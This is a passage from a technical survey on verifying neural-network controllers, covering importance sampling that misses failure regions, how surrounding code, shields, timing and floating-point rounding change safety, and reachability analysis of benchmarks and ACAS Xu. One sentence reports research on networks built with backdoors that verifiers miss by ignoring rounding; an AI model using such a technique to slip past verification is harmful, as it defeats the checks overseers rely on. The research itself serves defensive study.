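The more dangerous error is a proposal that overlooks a whole group of failures. Arief and colleagues prove this for a simple case, illustrated here with numbers. Let a disturbance X follow the standard normal distribution, and let the system fail if X is at least 4 or at most −3.6. The true failure probability is 1.9 × 10⁻⁴, and most of it comes from the negative side. An engineer who knows only about the positive side centers the proposal at 4. Samples below −3.6 then almost never occur, and the estimate settles near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, a sixth of the true value. With 5,000 runs, the standard error computed from the data is only about 3%, so the engineer cannot tell from the output that the estimate is wrong.

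The same thing happens when software chooses the proposal. The *cross-entropy method* draws samples, refits the proposal to those closest to failure, and repeats. In Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional test, failures lay around two separate points. With a single bell curve as the proposal, the method found the failures around only one point. Its estimate was about 50% too low, yet the reported relative error was mostly below 5%. They define relative error as variance divided by the squared mean, so 5% means a standard error of 22% of the estimate. Even so, the true value was more than four standard errors away. A splitting method's estimate was 30% to 40% too low. Two bell curves gave a good estimate, but choosing two requires knowing how many groups of failures there are.

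Adding more curves doesn't always solve the problem. In a five-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, the system failed whenever the disturbance was large enough in any direction. The probability of failure was about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, and proposals with 25, 50 and 75 curves all underestimated it.

Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, is designed to give an upper bound on the failure probability instead of an estimate. It assumes that failures are *monotone*, meaning that if a disturbance causes a failure, so does any disturbance that is at least as large in every component. It follows that if a tested disturbance is safe, so is any disturbance that is no larger in any component. The remaining region contains all the failures and perhaps some safe disturbances. A neural classifier smooths the boundary of this region without excluding any failures. An optimizer then finds the most likely points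 in the region, using the same kind of ReLU encoding as a network verifier, and the proposal distribution places a bell curve at each point.

Arief and colleagues also tested Deep-PrAE on a simulated car following a lead car whose driver changes the throttle at random every four seconds for a minute. Plain sampling produced no crashes in 10,000 runs. The simplest cross-entropy and splitting methods gave lower estimates of the crash probability than more flexible methods did, which suggests that the lower estimates were too low, although nobody knew the true probability.

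The following car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a fixed formula, and the only neural network was the classifier. The failures looked monotone in the plots, which makes sense for a formula that reacts to distance and speed. A neural network driving the car might handle hard braking, which it was trained on, but fail at some moderate braking pattern that was missing from its training. Failures would then no longer be monotone, and the guarantee would not apply.

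### Trials on control systems

Delecki and colleagues let the proposal depend on the current state. Their method, SPAIS, uses a small neural network to choose the disturbances at each step and trains it on runs that fail or come close. They compared it with plain sampling, the cross-entropy method and PG-AIS, an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. Each method had 50,000 runs per trial and ten trials per system:

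| System | Failure probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 81% | 53% | 47% | 6% |
| Car at a crosswalk | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 28% | 22% | 41% | 9% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 54% | 26% | 91% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 74% | 113% | 94% | 9% |

The percentages are average errors relative to a reference value from 10 million plain runs. For the pendulum, only about 196 of those runs failed, which gives the reference a standard error of 7%, so the comparison can't distinguish an error of 6% from a smaller one.

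The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it only one way. Its estimates were 54% too low on average, with a spread of just 5 percentage points, so agreement between repeated runs did not show that the estimates were right.

These trials do not show how well SPAIS would work on a neural controller. The pendulum and the car followed fixed rules, and the collision avoidance test assumed perfect perception, so it did not involve recognizing aircraft in camera images.

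Much of the work since then aims to keep proposals from missing failures. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, add a heavy-tailed distribution, which samples extreme disturbances more often. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) trains several flexible proposals that repel each other, so that they spread over different groups of failures, but it was tested on general reliability problems, not learned controllers. The Go2 study applies importance sampling to a learned policy and reserves part of its proposal for the ordinary distribution so that no scenario has probability zero.

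### What a safety margin in the sampling costs

Reserving part of the proposal in this way also limits the weights. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, draw a share α of their samples from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α), which allows a valid upper limit from a finite sample. With N runs, an average weighted failure of Z̄ and a sample variance of V, the limit is

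Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ)/(3(N − 1)).

The method was tested on an adaptive cruise control. A simple model that assumed braking at 8 m/s² supplied a set of supposedly safe start states, but the simulated car could brake at only 3 m/s². The gap between the limit and the true failure probability shrank roughly as 1/N, compared with about 1/√N for plain sampling.

This advantage depends on finding the failures. If none of the N runs fails, only the last term remains. For α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that term is about 17/N, so claiming that p is below 10⁻⁶ takes about 17 million runs, nearly six times as many as plain sampling.

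A better formula would reduce that number but could not remove the problem. If the possible disturbances fall into a million equally probable regions and the network fails in one unknown region, each run tests only one region, so a 95% chance of finding the failure takes at least 950,000 runs, however they are chosen. *Conformal prediction*, which uses past runs to bound how bad the next one will be, can need a similar number. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula by which a finite bound with an error probability of 10⁻⁶ requires at least 999,999 past runs. Using fewer runs requires knowledge about where failures can occur, such as a reliable score or a monotone failure region.

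### Searching for a single failure

*Falsification* searches for any run that violates φ, however unlikely. Delecki and colleagues list optimization, path planning and reinforcement learning as common ways to search. *Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. Both can find a failure much sooner than plain sampling because they can steer each new attempt toward one.

One failing run that the model allows refutes the claim that the controller never fails. It refutes the claim that p is below 10⁻⁶ only if the run itself has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶. For the vehicle that starts at (4, 1), a search would find the run with five brake failures, which has probability 10⁻⁵, so p is at least 10⁻⁵ and the second claim is false. With continuous disturbances, any single run has probability zero, so the engineer would have to estimate the probability of a region of runs around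 the failing one.

A search that finds no failures sets no upper limit on p. Its attempts are not random draws from the original model, so the formula for failure-free runs doesn't apply to them, and even a hundred thousand attempts may all have explored the same small region where no failures occur. A search that does find failures tends to find only one kind and gives little information about the others.

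Search results are still useful for estimation. Dietrich and colleagues first explore the start states with a statistical model that concentrates on the boundary between safe and failing states. They draw a region around the predicted failures, build the proposal from that region, and then compute the upper limit from new samples. If the exploration missed some failures, the samples from the original distribution can still reveal them, but only at the rate of plain sampling.

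## How the surrounding program changes the result

Sampling tests the controller as a whole, without examining its parts. The controller's ordinary code determines which inputs the network receives and how its output is used. With the same network, different code can give the braking vehicle a crash probability anywhere from 13.6% to 100%.

### One network in three programs

The simplest program passes d and v unchanged to the braking network, which keeps the vehicle's speed constant when d ≥ v(v+1)/2 and brakes otherwise. With this program, the vehicle crashes in 48.8% of runs from (6, 3) on the slippery road, where braking fails 20% of the time.

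A second program ignores the network's answer and brakes at every step until the vehicle stands still. Let S(d, v) be the probability that it stops in time. S is 0 if d is negative and 1 if the vehicle stands still with d ≥ 0. In all other states,

S(d, v) = 0.8 · S(d − v + 1, v − 1) + 0.2 · S(d − v, v).

Every step lowers the speed or the gap, so the calculation can begin with a slow vehicle near the wall and work backward:

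| State | If the brakes work | If they fail | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | crash | 0.8 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.96 |
| (2, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.992 |
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.9984 |
| (1, 2) | (0, 1) | crash | 0.64 |
| (2, 2) | (1, 1) | (0, 2), too fast to stop | 0.768 |
| (4, 2) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | 0.952 |
| (3, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 3), too fast to stop | 0.512 |
| (6, 3) | (4, 2) | (3, 3) | 0.864 |

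The crash probability is therefore 1 − 0.864 = 13.6%, the unavoidable minimum.

The third program uses the network's answers but passes each gap reading to the network one step late. At (6, 3) it has no earlier reading, so it passes 6, and the network holds. At (3, 3) it passes 6 again, and the network holds. At (0, 3) it passes 3 and the network brakes, but the vehicle is already at the wall, so it crashes in every run, even if the brakes always work.

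All theorems about the network remain true, including property N, which allows an action a only when d ≥ (v + a)(v + a + 1)/2. As with a faulty sensor, the network satisfies N only for the gap it receives. After the first step, the actual gap is the late reading minus the current speed, so subtracting v from the reading before calling the network would repair the program. Alternatively, a verifier could check a version of N with d − v in place of d. It would immediately find a counterexample in a reading of 6 and a speed of 3, where the actual gap is 3 but holding requires 6.

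Conversely, the program can compensate for a bad network. A network that accelerates in every state violates N at (6, 3) and in many other states. But if the program carries out an action only when the action meets the condition in N, and otherwise brakes (or holds if the vehicle is standing still), the invariant argument applies to the controller whatever the network outputs. With working brakes, the vehicle goes from (6, 3) through (4, 2), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, 1) to rest at (0, 0).

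| Network | Program | Property N | Crashes, working brakes | Crashes, slippery road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| braking network | passes everything on unchanged | holds | 0% | 48.8% |
| braking network | always brakes | holds | 0% | 13.6% |
| braking network | passes the gap one step late | holds | 100% | 100% |
| always accelerates | checks each action | violated | 0% | 38.6% |

So a network can satisfy its property in an unsafe system and violate it in a safe one.

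### Preparing the inputs

Programs usually scale a network's inputs to a common range. Suppose the training code divided the gap by 10, but the deployed program divides it by 9. The network then receives every gap as if it were 11% larger. Among the 50 states with gaps up to 9 and speeds up to 4, this changes only one action. At a gap of 9 and a speed of 4, the network should brake, but it receives the input for a gap of 10 and holds instead. The vehicle then crashes even if its brakes work.

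A network verifier would still prove N, because the network hasn't changed. An analysis that includes the division would find the error, but no number of runs from (6, 3) would, because they never pass through (9, 4).

Feature code causes a different problem for proofs because it makes the network's inputs depend on each other. On a race track, for example, the car's position determines its distance to the walls. If a verifier gets a separate range for each input, it also checks combinations that no position on the track can produce, and it may report a counterexample among them. Sampling avoids these false alarms because every input comes from an actual state of the model.

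Some programs choose among several networks. ACAS Xu, the aircraft advisory system, chooses among 45 networks based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. A proof about a whole encounter has to account for these switches, but the standard query format for network verifiers could refer to only one network at a time when Cordeiro and colleagues reviewed it. They name CAISAR, a verification platform with a richer language, as one way around this limit.

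Proving each network safe separately may not be enough if the program switches between them. One network might steer left around an obstacle and another right. Each would avoid it alone, but a program that alternates between them could drive straight into it. If two braking networks both satisfy N, however, the program can switch between them freely, because both preserve the same invariant.

A program may also store data from earlier steps, for example to smooth a noisy reading. Position and speed alone then no longer determine the next action. With the late-reading program, a vehicle that starts at (3, 3) brakes there, but one that arrives from (6, 3) holds. An exact analysis has to add the stored reading to the state, which can increase the number of states from 50 to 500. Sampling doesn't need this change, but the program's memory must be reset before each run. Otherwise, leftover values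 can affect the next run, and the runs are no longer independent.

*Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components* (Attala, 2023) covers only controllers without memory that repeat the same cycle. The method replaces such a controller with a neural network and proves that the new system's outputs stay within a fixed tolerance of the old system's. A safety proof for the old system therefore applies to the new one only if it still holds when the outputs differ by up to that tolerance. The method combines Isabelle, a general proof assistant, with the network verifier Marabou, and the case study is a Segway robot.

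### Turning the answer into a command

Many networks give every action a score. A program can *mask* unavailable actions, which means it ignores their scores and takes the highest-scoring action that remains. Masking prevents stalling, but the result can then depend on how the network ranks its lower-scoring actions. Suppose a network at (4, 2) scores braking at 0.7, accelerating at 0.2 and holding at 0.1, and the brakes are briefly unavailable. The program accelerates, which leads to (1, 3) and a certain crash. Holding would have led to (2, 2), where the vehicle could still stop.

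A proof that braking scores highest at (4, 2) does not cover this case. The verifier would have to show that, for every mask the code can produce, the highest-scoring action still allowed is safe. With nine actions, as on the race track, there are up to 511 masks, though analyzing the masking code may rule most of them out. Sampled runs include the mask automatically, but the estimate applies only to the network with its mask.

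*Clipping* limits a command to a permitted range. It can make a violation of a network property harmless, for example when the network outputs a braking force above the maximum and the program reduces it to the maximum. Clipping can also cause crashes. Suppose a network was trained for brakes that cut the speed by 2 per step. At (4, 3) it holds the speed, and at (1, 3) it commands a reduction of 2, which would stop the vehicle in time. If the program clips this to 1, the vehicle hits the wall. A network trained for the weaker brakes could have stopped the vehicle before the wall from (4, 3).

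In *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010) examined a research model of a NASA flight controller whose neural networks kept learning during flight. In slightly over half of 487 simulated tests, an output became NaN ("not a number"), the value computers use for an undefined result. A missing limit inside the network's code caused these failures.

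The team could not identify the cause of the failures from statistics alone. High values of one control gain almost guaranteed a failure, but failures occurred across the gain's whole range. The failures disappeared when the team removed the networks. The team then recorded the inputs and outputs of the network that controlled roll and found a step at which ordinary inputs produced NaN.

A model checker for C++ code traced the failures to a number passed to an exponential function without a check on its size. Limiting the number's size removed the failures. The model checker had run out of memory on the whole simulation, so it needed the sampled runs to identify which component and input to examine.

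### Shields and fallback controllers

The program that checks the accelerating network's actions is a *shield*, which replaces any proposed action that fails its safety check. Its main advantage is that the safety proof doesn't depend on the network. The engineer has to prove that the check is correct and that the fallback, here braking, is safe whenever it takes over. Retraining the network invalidates a sampled estimate but not this proof.

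The proof still depends on the shield's model of the world, which assumes working brakes. On the slippery road, the accelerating network crashes in 38.6% of runs even with the shield. The braking network does worse behind the same shield. It satisfies N, so the shield never intervenes, and it crashes in 48.8% of runs, the same rate as without the shield. At (6, 3), the accelerating network's proposal is so dangerous that the shield brakes immediately, but the shield lets the braking network hold for one more step.

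The way a shield's condition is written can also change the result. A shield that brakes when the gap is below a threshold and one that brakes unless the gap is at least the threshold behave the same for ordinary numbers, but differently if the gap is NaN. Under the usual rules of floating-point arithmetic, comparing NaN with any number by "less than" or "at least" gives false, so the first shield doesn't brake and the second does.

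On a slippery road no action is completely safe, so a shield has to compare probabilities. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, describe a method that can do this by SMC while the system runs. It uses a *task policy*, which pursues rewards, and a *backup policy*, which learns to minimize the probability of a violation. Before each action, the shield does the following:

1. It takes the action proposed by the task policy.
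2. It calculates or estimates the probability of a violation if the backup policy takes over after that action.
3. It accepts the action if this probability is below the threshold for the current step.
4. Otherwise it uses the backup policy's action.

In the braking example, suppose the backup policy always brakes and the shield's threshold is a 20% chance of a crash. At (6, 3), holding for one step and then braking leads to a crash with probability 48.8%, so the shield rejects holding. A few dozen simulated runs are enough to distinguish 48.8% from 20%.

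However, the simulation has to use the right failure rate. RECREG can learn its model from observed transitions. If that model put the brake failure rate at 5% instead of 20%, the estimated crash probability after holding would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and the shield would let the vehicle hold. More simulated runs would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the failure rate.

Goodall and Belardinelli guarantee that their learned model is accurate enough only if the program has tried every action in every state a certain number of times. For the 50-state braking example, with a horizon of seven steps, a tolerance of 0.01 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 200 million trials of each action in each state, before multiplying by a constant factor. The guarantee is useful as theory, but an engineer could hardly collect that much data even for this simplified vehicle.

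Goodall and Belardinelli's first theorem also needs a small correction. Under the theorem, the shielded system stays within a total allowed risk r if the backup policy alone has a risk below r and the step thresholds add up to at most r. In the braking example, suppose r is 13.8% and each of ten steps has a threshold of 1.38%. The thresholds add up to r, and the backup policy, which always brakes, has a risk of 13.57%, so both conditions are met.

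The shield makes the braking network brake at first, and 64% of runs reach (3, 1). There the network proposes to hold, which raises the risk from 0.16% to 0.8%. This is below the threshold, so the shield accepts. The total risk is then

13.57% + 0.64 × 0.64% ≈ 13.98%,

which is slightly more than r. A valid bound is the backup policy's own risk plus the sum of the thresholds.

In tests on small grid tasks with known probabilities, RECREG earned higher rewards than ProbShield, a competing shield, in all four environments. Its measured safety exceeded the requirement in three. In the fourth, a media-streaming task, measured safety was 95.1%, with a spread of 0.9 points, and the requirement was 96%. A version for the Atari game Seaquest checks actions by simulating them in a learned model of the game. It had few violations and better scores than the methods tested against it, but its guarantee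 holds only if the learned model is accurate.

Checking by simulation takes a lot of computation when the shielded controller is also tested by sampling. Suppose each run has 50 decisions and the probability of any wrong check in a run should be at most 0.5%. Each check is then allowed an error probability of δ = 0.0001, and for ε = 0.01 Okamoto's bound requires about 49,500 simulated runs per decision. Testing the controller with 18,445 runs would take about 46 billion simulated runs inside the shield. A sequential test would often stop much sooner, as it would for the 48.8% above.

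### Answers that arrive too late

A slow network can have the same effect as a late reading. Suppose each call takes slightly more than one control step, and the vehicle holds its speed until the first answer arrives. The network computes the order to brake at (3, 3), but the order takes effect at (0, 3), and the vehicle crashes. Most simulators miss this because they pause the simulated world while the network computes, and a proof about f does not account for time.

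Interrupts can cause rarer timing errors. An *interrupt* makes the processor pause the control program to do something else, and it may strike between reading the gap and reading the speed. Suppose this leaves the program with an old gap reading at any given step with probability q, and the brakes always work. From (6, 3), a single old reading at (3, 3), (1, 2) or (0, 1) is enough to cause a crash. The crash probability is therefore

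1 − (1 − q)³ ≈ 3q.

For q = 0.0001 this is about 0.03%. If the simulator never triggers the interrupt, the estimate will be zero, however many runs are made. A static analysis also misses this case if it assumes that the two readings always belong together. The analyst has to include the interrupt in the model, either with a probability, for sampling, or as an event that may happen at any step, for a proof.

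### Analyzing program and network together

Christakis, Eniser and colleagues, in *Automated Safety Verification of Programs Invoking Neural Networks*, presented in 2021 the first method that closely combines an analysis of C code with an analysis of the network it calls. Both parts use *abstract interpretation*, which follows sets of possible values through a program instead of single values. They exchange information at every network call:

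1. The program analysis determines which inputs can reach the call and passes this set to the network analysis.
2. The network analysis returns a set that contains every possible answer to those inputs.
3. The program analysis continues with these answers to the next call, and repeats the loop until another pass adds no new values.

Without this exchange, the program analysis would have to allow for every possible network output. For the braking vehicle at (6, 3), one possible output is to accelerate, which leads to (2, 4) and a crash, so the analysis could not prove the vehicle safe.

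The network analysis and the program analysis have to exchange enough detail to avoid false alarms. Suppose the braking vehicle has working brakes and starts at a speed of 3 with a gap of 6, 7 or 8. The first two calls return "hold" and "brake", after which the speed is 2 and the gap is 1, 2 or 3. The network now brakes for gaps of 1 and 2 and holds for 3, so the network analysis returns both actions. If the program analysis doesn't record which action belongs to which gap, it has to consider holding at a gap of 1, which would cause a crash. Treating the gap of 3 as a separate case removes this false alarm.

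Christakis and colleagues had similar problems with imprecise analysis. If their vehicle's possible moves were numbers 1 and 7, a single interval containing both would also include 2 to 6, which could make a safe program look unsafe. They therefore used a method that can represent several separate intervals. They also added a special analysis for reading the track map, because imprecise reading could place walls where there were none.

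Their program has about 400 lines of C code and drives a car on the same three race tracks that Gros and colleagues used. The analysis examined each start cell separately and tried to prove that the car reaches the goal within 50 steps without a crash. At any step the acceleration could fail, but not within three cells of an obstacle. In a second version, the network itself was uncertain: the analysis allowed any action whose confidence score might exceed 0.25. Two network analyzers, DeepSymbol and ERAN, proved the following numbers of start cells safe for well-trained networks:

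| Track | Failing acceleration: DeepSymbol / ERAN | Uncertain network: DeepSymbol / ERAN |
|---|---|---|
| Barto-small | 216 / 214 | 170 / 181 |
| Barto-big | 455 / 459 | 109 / 131 |
| Ring | 499 / 485 | 195 / 203 |

By a count of the published map, Barto-small has 233 possible start cells, so the method proved more than 90% of them safe in the first version. Analyzing the program alone proved no start cell safe on any track. With failing acceleration, analyzing one start cell took 8 to 19 minutes on average, depending on the track and the analyzer.

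These proofs cover every permitted pattern of failures, which sampling cannot do. But they assume that no failures occur near obstacles. When Christakis and colleagues reduced this failure-free zone to two cells around each obstacle, and then to one, they could prove fewer start cells safe each time. They did not test removing the zone entirely because they expected the system to be too noisy for any proof. Sampling can still give a probability in that case.

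The analysis results also depend on how well the network is trained. The analysis generally proved fewer cells safe for worse networks, but on Barto-big it proved crash avoidance, without reaching the goal, more often for a poorly trained network than for a moderately trained one. Christakis and colleagues suspect that the poorly trained network had learned to avoid crashes before it learned to make progress.

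Finally, they added code similar to a shield. Before each move, the program called the network one or three extra times to simulate the next moves. If the simulation ended in a crash, the program reversed the proposed acceleration. For a moderately trained network on Barto-small, they could then prove some additional start cells safe. The average time per cell rose from 28 minutes to 72 minutes with one extra call and 107 minutes with three. A few cells were provable with one extra call but not with three, because the longer program was harder to analyze precisely.

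### The network as code

Network verifiers usually analyze a mathematical function, but the computer runs code with finite precision. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. For example, (−1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0 because 99,999,999 is rounded to 10⁸, while −1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives −1.

Suppose a network computes the margin d − v(v+1)/2, adding and subtracting 10⁸ along the way, and holds if the result is at least 0. At d = 5 and v = 3, the exact margin is −1. Depending on the order of operations, the network either brakes and the vehicle stops in time, or rounding makes it hold and the vehicle crashes. A verifier that uses exact real numbers would treat both versions as the same safe network.

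Training is unlikely to produce numbers this large by accident, but researchers have used the effect deliberately. Cordeiro and colleagues describe work by Zombori and others, who built networks with backdoors that verifiers miss if they ignore rounding. Jia and Rinard found floating-point inputs that break properties proved for real numbers. Conversely, some counterexamples reported in the verification competition may not exist in the code that runs.

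A network file doesn't specify every operation exactly. ONNX, the standard exchange format, does not prescribe the order of additions. Parallel processors may change that order from one execution to the next, and some software chooses among several algorithms for the same layer at run time. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

*Quantization* replaces floating-point numbers with small integers, usually of 8 bits. It avoids several of these problems because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no number overflows. But it also changes the function the network computes, so a proof for the original network does not automatically cover the quantized one. Verifying the quantized network requires other methods, such as solvers that work on individual bits.

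In principle, a general software verifier could check the final code, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight leading software verifiers on 912 examples, from single activation functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The verifiers often gave wrong answers, could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and did not fully support the standard mathematical library. They have improved unevenly over the years but are still far behind specialized network verifiers.

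### What sampling includes and what it misses

Sampling can test the complete program without a mathematical description of it. If the simulator calls the deployed code on the deployed hardware, the runs include the code's scaling, masks, shield, library functions and rounding. The results don't cover the code a vehicle would use if the simulator runs its own copy of the network, as in the first DSMC studies.

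Simulations may not execute every branch of a program. If a faulty branch is used in one run in 100,000, a sample of 18,445 runs has an 83% chance of missing it. The upper limit on the failure probability is still valid, but the engineer doesn't learn that the fault exists. Static analysis examines the branch no matter how rarely it is used, but it may also report branches that can never be reached. An engineer can therefore combine the two methods, using static analysis to identify suspicious branches and then starting simulations just before them to see what happens there.

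### After a change to the program

An estimate from a set of runs applies only to the program that produced them. Changing the program can change the action taken in some states, which changes the Markov chain. The old estimate of 13.6% for the program that always brakes therefore does not apply to the program that passes late readings, even though both contain the same network.

Old runs can be useful if the change is small. The engineer can feed the recorded inputs to the new program and look for the first step at which its command differs from the old program's. Up to that step, the old run is also a valid run of the new program, so the engineer keeps that part and simulates the rest again with fresh random numbers. Runs with no difference are kept whole. If 2% of 18,445 runs contain a difference, only about 370 need new simulations.

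The share of runs in which the two programs' commands differ also limits how far apart their crash probabilities can be, because all other runs are the same. If the commands differ in none of the 18,445 runs, the crash probabilities are at most 0.02 percentage points apart, with 95% confidence. This bound holds for the scaling error above, which changes nothing on runs from (6, 3), but it would not apply to a vehicle that starts at (9, 4). Switching from the plain program to the one that always brakes changes the first command in every run, so none of the old runs can be reused.

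This method requires the recorded data to include everything that can affect a command, such as stored readings and the time each call takes. A new compiler or processor can change rounding and timing even if nobody edits the program, so the engineer also has to compare the commands on the new system.

Proofs need a similar check. The theorem about f still holds, but the engineer has to redo the parts of the proof that concern the program. For the braking vehicle with working brakes, the engineer can keep the same invariant and only has to show that the new controller still satisfies the condition in N for the actual gap and speed.

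## Proofs and exact probabilities for the whole loop

The invariant for the braking vehicle came from a formula for its stopping distance. Most systems have no such simple formula, but software can still compute which states the closed loop can reach and check whether any of them is unsafe. Such a *reachability analysis* begins with a whole set of start states and alternates between two calculations:

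1. A network verifier bounds the network's outputs for all states in the current set.
2. A second program bounds where those outputs can take the system before the next call to the network. The result is the new current set.

If no set up to the time limit contains an unsafe state, every run from the start set is safe up to that limit.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a robot should follow a line and starts at most 1 meter away from it. When it is x meters off, its network outputs a correction of −x/2, so the deviation halves at every step. After ten steps the robot is within a millimeter of the line.

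If x is between −1 and 1, the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5. Plain interval arithmetic, by contrast, adds these two ranges and puts the next deviation between −1.5 and 1.5. It does not track how the correction depends on the deviation, so it allows a robot on the far right to steer farther right. The interval grows by half at every step, and after ten steps it extends 58 meters to each side.

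Straight-line bounds preserve the connection. If a verifier shows that the correction is always within 0.01 of −x/2, each step turns a set of half-width r into one of half-width r/2 + 0.01, and the half-width settles at 2 centimeters. It stays small because the loop halves earlier errors at each step. In a loop that enlarged deviations by 10% per step, the same error of 1 centimeter per step would add up to 16 centimeters after ten steps and almost 1,400 meters after a hundred.

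A tool can also cut the start set into smaller boxes and analyze each one separately. The amount of computation grows quickly, since halving the range of each of 12 state variables already gives 4,096 boxes.

### Twelve benchmarks

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four current tools performed on 12 benchmarks in which a neural network controls a simulated system. ARCH-COMP is a yearly "friendly competition" that compares tools without ranking them. One participant, CROWN-Reach, extends the network verifier α,β-CROWN to closed loops. A selection of the results:

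| Benchmark | State variables | Time limit (control steps) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s (50) | all four tools proved it |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s (20) | three tools proved it, one refuted it |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 s (20) | three tools refuted it |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s (50) | two tools proved it, one was inconclusive |
| Robot navigation | 4 | 6 s (30) | two tools proved it for a standard network, all four for a robustly trained one |
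| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s (40) | no tool proved it |
| CartPole | 4 | 10 s (500) | one tool proved it for a smaller start set |

The networks have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than some that verifiers can analyze in isolation. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that the repeated interaction between network and system causes much of the difficulty. CartPole fits this explanation, because its controller, which balances a pole on a cart, acts every 0.02 seconds and so makes 500 calls in ten seconds. The tool CORA completed a proof only after shrinking the range of each of the four start variables to 40%, which leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the original start set.

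The tool JuliaReach had a similar problem with the quadrotor. Its proof covers 1% of the range in each of six variables, which is a trillionth of the start set. CORA proved the requirement for the whole set in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach did so in 58 minutes by dividing the set into 1,024 boxes.

In the docking benchmark, a spacecraft must obey a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Simulations suggested that it does, but over the 40 seconds CORA's computed set grew too large to prove this. JuliaReach found a proof when it halved the range of the starting velocities. Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on the nonlinear speed limit, because the dynamics and the network are fairly simple.

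The disagreement about the pendulum comes from a difference in the surrounding program. Three tools assumed that the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds and holds it in between. The fourth, immrax, can only analyze a network that reacts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum really does violate its requirement. (For another benchmark, which concerns the attitude of a rigid body, the report's table lists immrax's result as a refutation while its text describes a proof.)

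Verification time also depends on how the network was trained. CORA took 412 seconds for the standard navigation network and about two seconds for one trained to tolerate disturbances. The tools solved essentially the same cases as in 2025, although JuliaReach became much faster on several of them.

### Working backward from a collision

Most proofs about ACAS Xu, the aircraft advisory system, concern single advisories. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backward from collisions to check whether the closed loop of an early prototype prevents them.

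In the noiseless braking example, three states could lead to the crash state (−1, 1) in one step: (0, 2) by braking, (0, 1) by holding and (0, 0) by accelerating. The network brakes at (0, 2), but it doesn't hold at (0, 1) or accelerate at (0, 0), so only (0, 2) remains. One step earlier, the same test leaves only (2, 3), and before that only (5, 4). If the top speed is 4, the search ends there. It never reaches the start state (6, 3), and neither do the searches from other crash states.

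With the scaling error from the previous section, the controller holds at (9, 4), which leads directly to (5, 4). The backward search would therefore find this fault, which no run from (6, 3) can reveal.

Aircraft positions and speeds vary continuously, so Bak and Tran changed the surrounding program to round positions, speeds and headings to a grid before it calls a network. All states in a grid cell then produce the same network input, so a single call determines the advisory for the whole cell. The method needs no access to the network's weights and works for any type of network.

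The backward search is harder because the choice among the 45 networks depends partly on the previous advisory, issued a second earlier, which the search hasn't reached yet. The search therefore has to try all five possible advisories at every step. It stops with a counterexample if it gets back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active.

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favor the system: perfect sensors, immediate obedience to every advisory, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. They split the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation, into about 1.27 million parts. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute. Replaying such encounters with the original program, without rounding, also led to collisions:

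- An aircraft flying at 140 feet per second meets an intruder flying at 1,113. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but that is too late.
- A slow aircraft has already left the path of a fast intruder behind it. The system turns it back into that path.
- An aircraft flying at 964 feet per second collides with an intruder that started at a different altitude. Within 75 seconds the program uses ten of the 45 networks.
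- An intruder flying at only 390 feet per second causes a collision after more than two and a half minutes. Shortly before it, the advisory changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn.

In the last case, Bak and Tran suspect that the problem comes from how the program encodes angles. As the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, its bearing jumps from −180° to 180°. The two values describe the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

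The third case shows that the selection logic can matter for safety. For aircraft speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the rounded system was safe if both aircraft stayed at the same altitude. In that situation, the program uses only five of the networks, one for each previous advisory. The system was unsafe when the vertical separation was shrinking and the program moved from one group of networks to the next. This doesn't prove that the switching caused the collision, but an analysis of the five networks alone would have missed the collision.

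Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, in about 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The proof applies only to the program with the rounding step, so an engineer who relies on it must deploy that step too. They consider the rounded controller attractive for certification because it behaves like a large lookup table. The proof checks for collisions only once per second, but two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the whole danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that slightly enlarging the sets would cover the moments between checks.

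### Bounding a probability

Reachability analysis makes no distinction between likely and unlikely failures, so on the slippery road every controller would count as unsafe from (6, 3), including the best one. Several methods therefore combine sets of states with probabilities.

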